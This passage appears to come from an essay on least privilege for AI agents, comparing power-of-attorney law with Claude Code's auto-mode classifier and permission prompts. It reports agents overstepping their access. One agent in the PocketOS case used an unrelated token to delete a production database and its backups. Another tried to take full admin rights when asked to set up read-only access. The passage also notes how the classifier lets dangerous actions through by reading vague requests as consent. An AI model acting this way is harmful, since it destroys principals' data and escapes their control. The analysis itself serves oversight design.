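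An AI system's abilities are harder to limit than its access. Arbital's *Limited AGI* extends the argument for bounded tasks from a system's goals to its abilities. A system with limited tasks may need only limited material and cognitive powers, so its designers could leave out a dangerous kind of search instead of ensuring it returns the right answer. But according to Arbital, ability in one field often comes from a general architecture, so an AGI wouldn't have separate modules for cars and planes that its designers could set to different levels.

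Today's language models have the same problem. The model that corrects the museum's opening hours can also write scripts and search a computer for passwords. The director can withhold the administrator password but can't remove the model's knowledge of where people usually leave passwords.

In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers the extremely ambitious goal of stopping other AGIs from destroying the world soon after the first one exists. He wants the first AGI to carry out the least dangerous plan, judged by the thinking it requires rather than by how risky its physical actions look. Most of the system's searches would stay within one field. It would need explicit permission to search for strategies across every field, and the operators would check the results before going further. Even this goal, then, would not give the system a general licence. But Yudkowsky thinks searches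 across every field are sometimes necessary, so he doesn't claim that the goal could be achieved without broad powers.

### How the law limits a general agent

What powers come with a broad mandate is an old question in agency law. A *special agent* has authority for a particular transaction or set of transactions, and the textbook chapter *Agency Law* gives the example of a real estate broker. A *general agent* can carry out a broad range of transactions, as the manager of a business does in an example from the course publisher Lumen Learning. Some lawyers have argued that the two differ only in degree, since every agent's authority has limits.

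A general agent still can't do everything that might serve the principal's purposes. The clearest example is the power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, lists acts that the agent can do only if the document expressly authorises them. They include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing a beneficiary and passing the authority on to someone else. Even a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do doesn't cover these acts. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) and the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) contain the list in nearly the same words.

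Imagine that Ruth is going into hospital and appoints her neighbour Tom. The table shows what he may do under three different documents.

| What Tom wants to do | "Sell my car" | "Do everything I could do" | "Sell my car and make gifts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell Ruth's car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay her electricity bill | No | Yes | No |
| Give her niece $500 | No | No | Yes |
| Change the beneficiary of her life insurance | No | No | No |

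A narrow document can allow a gift that the widest one doesn't, because the exclusions depend on the kind of act and not on how broad Ruth's purpose is. The drafters excluded these acts because they could endanger the principal's property and her plans for her estate. Ruth doesn't have to think of the exclusions herself, because the legislature has already stated them for everyone who signs such a document. Even with the power to make gifts, Tom can't give himself Ruth's money unless the document says so, because he isn't her spouse, ancestor or descendant.

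Section 201 determines what Tom may do, but it doesn't stop him from doing more. If he has Ruth's banking password, he can still send her savings to a friend. A bank that accepts the document in good faith doesn't have to investigate whether he is using it properly, so Ruth may not discover the loss until afterwards. Under least privilege, Tom would have an account that can only pay bills, which would prevent the transfer.

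The section also applies only to powers of attorney. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has conveyed. A shop manager can reasonably believe that the owner wants many things done, while a courier with one parcel can't. Under this general rule, a broader mandate does bring broader authority.

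Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves much open, and Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, whether its conduct has implicit limits, when it must seek consent and whether it may delegate. He thinks agency law can supply principles for answering these questions, but he doubts that monitoring will work well when an agent makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical infrastructure as well as new law.

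Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software setting that resembles section 201. A separate model, the classifier, reviews potentially risky actions before they run. The classifier has more than twenty default rules against kinds of action, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. These rules apply whatever the task, and a general request doesn't lift them. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

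In a test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the code's recorded history. Section 201 also bars inferring permission for a particular risky act from a general grant, but a court can take its time applying that rule after the event, while the classifier has to decide before each action.

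### What confinement costs

If the museum's agent can only write proposals, somebody else has to book the advertisements, invite the schools and change the ticket prices. The agent is then advising on how to raise visitor numbers rather than raising them. The director could approve each action instead, but this defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this problem with the product's original permissions. Claude Code asked before every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

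A sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can work freely, avoids these interruptions. But Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The museum's agent would need network access for nearly all of its work.

How much limiting an agent's powers hinders it depends on in what way its objective is broad. A permissive objective often needs few powers, because the agent can choose a method that fits the access it has. An open-ended objective needs lasting access, but that access can be narrow. For example, an account that can edit only one page is enough to correct the museum's opening hours once or to keep them correct for ten years.

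A more ambitious objective requires more access, and brings more unstated constraints, mostly when the work is varied. A broad objective is therefore hard to separate from broad powers mainly when it is ambitious and calls for many kinds of action, as raising visitor numbers does. These are also the jobs people would most like to hand over.

Even an agent with a broad objective may not need all its permissions at once. Suppose it needs the ticket records in March, to find out which days are quiet, and an email account in April, to advertise those days. If it never has both at once and keeps no copy of the records, it can't email visitors' payment details to a stranger. The director still has to worry about what the agent might do with each permission, but not about what it might do with both together.

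Someone has to grant and revoke each permission, though. OpenAI also warns that if an agent's scope is so narrow that the user must confirm trivial actions, the user could get into the habit of confirming everything.

### How people grant access

There is some evidence that users gradually stop paying close attention to the permission prompts they approve. Anthropic describes this pattern, and it is the source of the 93% approval rate that Ji and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the rate at 97%.

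Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to review an agent's plans far more critically than its individual permission requests. But they can also reject a plan for reasons such as its order or style, so the two rates don't measure caution in the same way.

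A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

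The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have become bored sooner. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But if real users tire similarly, longer jobs get weaker supervision. A broad objective would then tend to come with broad powers even when the work doesn't need them, because the user has stopped reading the permission prompts.

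Many users go further and turn off permission prompts for some or all commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of the rules were loose enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. A standing rule stays in force after the job it was written for, so a user who wrote one for a large project may later give the agent the same access for a five-minute repair.

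The agent can also choose more access than the task requires, even when the request is narrow and specifies the level of access. Within Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

### PocketOS and the access that tasks leave behind

Nothing blocked such an attempt in the PocketOS deletion. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the company founder's account. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the database and the backups with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident report with an AI-generated summary, the deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

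The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* describes how an agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live data and recent backups. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for software. The token reportedly came from a file unrelated to the task and was meant for adding and removing web domains. PocketOS hadn't realised that it also allowed the deletion of storage volumes. The Verge reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account.

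Accounts of the cause differ. Ji and colleagues emphasise that the instruction didn't enforce the boundary around the staging environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* emphasises that the agent had production-level access, and quotes Crane's description of "systemic failures".

The deletion had more to do with the agent's access than with the wording of its instruction. A clearer instruction might have helped, but it would still have relied on the agent to recognise that the volume was outside the boundary. A token that could only manage domains would have made the deletion impossible, however badly the agent misunderstood its task.

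The case counts against the idea that small tasks come with small powers, because the agent had a routine job but could destroy live data. One incident can't show how often this happens, and an uneventful repair with an equally powerful token would not have made the news. But the incident does show that a principal may not know how much access an agent has. PocketOS never decided to let the agent delete live data, so even a careful comparison of the task with the permissions it had knowingly granted would have missed the danger.

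It also shows how a series of short tasks can build up broad access. Someone had created the token to manage domains, and it was still in a file when an agent found it while doing a different job. If the museum's director gives an agent fifty small tasks in a year, each with one new permission, and never withdraws any, the agent will have fifty permissions during the last task, even if that task is only to correct the Sunday opening hours. It would have only one if each permission expired with its task.

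Short tasks make this easier, because a person can more easily see which permissions they need and there is an obvious time to withdraw access. But the director has to withdraw that access, or set it to expire from the start.
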